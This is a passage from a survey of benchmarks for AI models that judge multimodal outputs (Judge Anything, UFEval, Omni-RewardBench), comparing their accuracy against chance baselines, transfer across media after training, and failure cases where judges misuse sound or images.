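*Judge Anything* (Pu, Wang and colleagues, March 2025) was an earlier attempt at a shared benchmark. It covers 15 combinations of input and output, such as text to video or image to sound, with 100 requests for each. Four models responded to every request. Human annotators scored 6,000 responses from 1 to 5 and compared 3,000 pairs, with ties allowed. The two formats permit different numbers of verdicts, which matters when comparing pairwise results with single scores.

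The main results are for a panel of five judges that includes GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The panel compares pairs of responses by majority vote and rates single responses by averaging the judges' scores. The judges used a checklist written for each request. The outputs are text in "understanding" tasks and images, video or sound in "generation" tasks.

A judge that guessed at random among first, second and tie would be right 33% of the time. One that picked a random score from 1 to 5 would match the human score 20% of the time. To put the results on one scale, we can calculate how far each has moved from guessing towards perfection:

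progress = (accuracy − chance) / (100% − chance)

| Task and format | Accuracy | Chance | Progress from chance to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, pairwise | 66.55% | 33% | 50% |
| Understanding, single scores | 42.79% | 20% | 28% |
| Generation, pairwise | 53.37% | 33% | 30% |
| Generation, single scores | 30.05% | 20% | 13% |

The panel did worse on generation in both formats, but its 30.05% rate of matching human scores probably understates its ability. Each of the five judges matched human scores more often, at rates from 30.6% to 41.8%, yet the panel's scores correlated more strongly with human scores (0.56) than any single judge's did. The panel probably matches less often because it averages the judges' scores. If four judges give a response a 4 and one gives it a 3, the panel's score is 3.8, which is close to a human score of 4 but doesn't match it.

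Random guessing is also too low a baseline when the human verdicts are unbalanced. In video editing, people preferred the second response in about 86% of pairs, so always choosing it would beat GPT-4o's 78% with a plain prompt and nearly match Gemini 1.5 Pro's 88.5%. With the checklist, GPT-4o called every video-editing pair a tie, and its accuracy fell to 3%. Drops like this partly explain its low average on generation with checklists (30.3%, against 52.6% with a plain prompt), but they are weak evidence of whether it can see the difference between two videos.

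Checklists helped Gemini 1.5 Pro the most. On understanding tasks, its exact agreement with human scores rose from 37% to 55%, while GPT-4o's rose from 38% to 42%. Gemini 1.5 Pro drafted the checklists, which people then edited, so it may have improved more partly because the instructions were in a form that suited it.

Pu and colleagues also tried six general criteria: relevance, trustworthiness, creativity, clarity, coherence and completeness. Some of these suit one medium much better than another. Coherence is easy to judge in an essay, for example, but it is much less clear what it means for a sound effect made to accompany a video. When a criterion hardly applied, people tended to prefer the response that was better overall, whereas AI judges often called a tie. People's verdicts on the separate criteria followed their overall choice more closely on generation tasks than on understanding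 tasks, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. A benchmark that uses the same criteria for every medium therefore may not measure the same thing in each.

### What training carries over

A shared benchmark is better suited to showing how training on one medium affects judgments of another, because the same items can test a model before and after training. Jin and colleagues trained MiniCPM-o 2.6 on different parts of their collection of preferences, which contains no generated sounds or 3D objects. The table gives its accuracy on pairs with a winner:

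| Training data | Text answers | Images | Videos | Sounds | 3D objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 58.5 | 61.2 | 54.8 | 54.9 |
| Text answers only | 85.2 | 51.5 | 49.8 | 58.1 | 56.1 |
| Generated images and videos only | 59.8 | 67.8 | 73.6 | 58.8 | 77.3 |
| Everything | 85.8 | 67.1 | 72.7 | 66.4 | 77.7 |
| Everything except samples with free-text criteria | 62.3 | 68.0 | 68.9 | 66.2 | 73.9 |

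Training on text answers reduced the model's accuracy on images and videos to about the level of guessing. Training on images and videos sharply reduced its accuracy on text but raised its accuracy on 3D objects by 22 points, which makes sense because the judge is shown those objects as pictures. Training on the combined data avoided both losses and improved judgments of sound by almost 12 points, although the data included no sound.

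The judge in the last row learns only general preferences, without the samples that state a criterion. Its accuracy falls by more than 23 points on text answers but rises slightly on images. This supports the suspicion that general image quality decides most of the image items, whatever the criterion.

In *UFEval* (May 2025), Hong, Ying and colleagues asked whether learning to judge some dimensions of quality helps a model judge dimensions it has never seen. They built FRABench, a collection of 60,400 pairs of outputs with about 325,000 labels. It covers 112 dimensions, which the paper calls aspects, across 28 sub-tasks in text and images, but does not include video or audio. Some aspects apply widely, such as fluency for text, and others are specific to a task, such as engagingness for stories.

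GPT-4o supplied most of the labels, but human scores on three aspects of generated images come from an existing dataset. Three people labelled about 12,900 of the test samples. Their labels allow a more independent test, because a judge trained on GPT-4o's labels can agree with GPT-4o by learning its mistakes.

Hong and colleagues used 18 sub-tasks to train Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, and called the result UFEval. They kept the other ten sub-tasks for testing, along with 27 aspects that never appeared in training. These are the percentages of agreement with human labels on the unseen aspects:

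| Judge | Text | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, before training | 49.1 | 46.0 |
| UFEval, after training | 78.3 | 66.1 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 74.2 |

Training therefore carries over to new aspects by a large amount. Hong and colleagues also report gains on two other groups of tasks, answers about images and outputs that mix text with images, but the evidence there is less clear. For both groups, every judge has exactly the same human-agreement figures on unseen aspects as on familiar ones, so either the two tests share their items or the table contains an error.

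It is also uncertain what the model learned. Hong and colleagues argue that skills transfer because aspects are related, so learning to judge engagement helps a model judge creativity. But a judge could also do well on a new aspect by repeating its overall verdict. A stricter test would use conflicts like those in Multi-Crit, so that one output is better on a familiar aspect and the other is better on the new one.

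### Sound and picture in the same question

The benchmarks above mostly test one medium at a time. *Omni-RewardBench* (Chan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead tests judges on questions that combine text and sound with an image or video. It appeared at the language-processing conference ACL in July 2026 and is unrelated to Jin and colleagues' benchmark of the same name. Each of its 1,375 items has a question, a better answer and a worse one. All the answers are text, and the judge picks the better one without a separate criterion.

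Eight models answered each question, and a panel of eight models scored the answers. To combine the panel's opinions, Chan and colleagues used a Borda count, which depends only on each evaluator's ranking:

points from one evaluator = number of answers − rank

With eight answers, first place earns seven points and last place earns none. The team dropped answers whose scores varied too much between evaluators, then paired the highest-ranked remaining answer with the lowest. Graduate researchers then checked every item and corrected or discarded rankings they disagreed with. Choosing the extremes and removing disputed answers makes the labels more reliable, but the resulting pairs are easier to judge than two answers of similar quality.

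Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can take all the inputs directly, had the highest accuracy at 83.8%, averaged over both orders of the answers. GPT-4o reached 81.9% using another model's written description of the sound instead of the audio. InternVL3-78B, an open model that also relied on descriptions, scored 78.8%, while Ola-7B, the best open model that processed the sound itself, scored 74.5%.

Descriptions may work well because many questions need only a simple fact about the sound, such as whether it is a drum or a horn. They would be less useful for judging emphasis and tone, which speech benchmarks test, unless they mentioned those qualities.

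Chan and colleagues also had each judge score the two answers separately, which lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy to 71.9%. Chance accuracy in this format isn't 50%, because giving both answers the same score counts as an error. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny, a small open model, was only 0.65% accurate. Choosing at random would be far more accurate, so this result must come mainly from tied scores.

Individual mistakes show problems that a single-medium test would not reveal. In one item, a video shows a woman standing on a rock in calm water, and the question is whether the water is making a sound. The recording contains continuous splashing, so the answer is yes. Qwen-Omni-7B relied on the picture instead, preferring the answer "no", which described the absence of visible splashes, and criticizing the correct answer for not mentioning the picture.

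In another item, a man and a puppy play on a beach while waves break and a woman speaks. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified both the picture and the sounds correctly, but judged that they didn't match because no woman was visible, though she could have been behind the camera. Better perception would not have prevented this mistake, because the model failed to work out how the picture and sounds fit together.

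The benchmark predicts how useful a judge will be for choosing answers. Chan and colleagues had MiniCPM-o 2.6 write 16 answers to each question and used different judges to pick the best. Judges with higher benchmark scores tended to pick better answers, with a correlation of 0.94 on OmniBench and 0.72 on the DailyOmni dataset. The DailyOmni result is more informative because OmniBench is one of the four sources of the benchmark's questions.

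A judge that selects the right answers may not be using the audio, however, because contradictions or weak reasoning may reveal which answers are wrong. Removing the sound and its description would show how many items a judge can get right without them, as blank images do for judges of pictures. Tests of music judges in October 2026 included such a control. Without the audio, the correlation between the judges' scores and experts' quality ratings fell to 0.01–0.05, so the remaining inputs gave the judges almost no information about quality.
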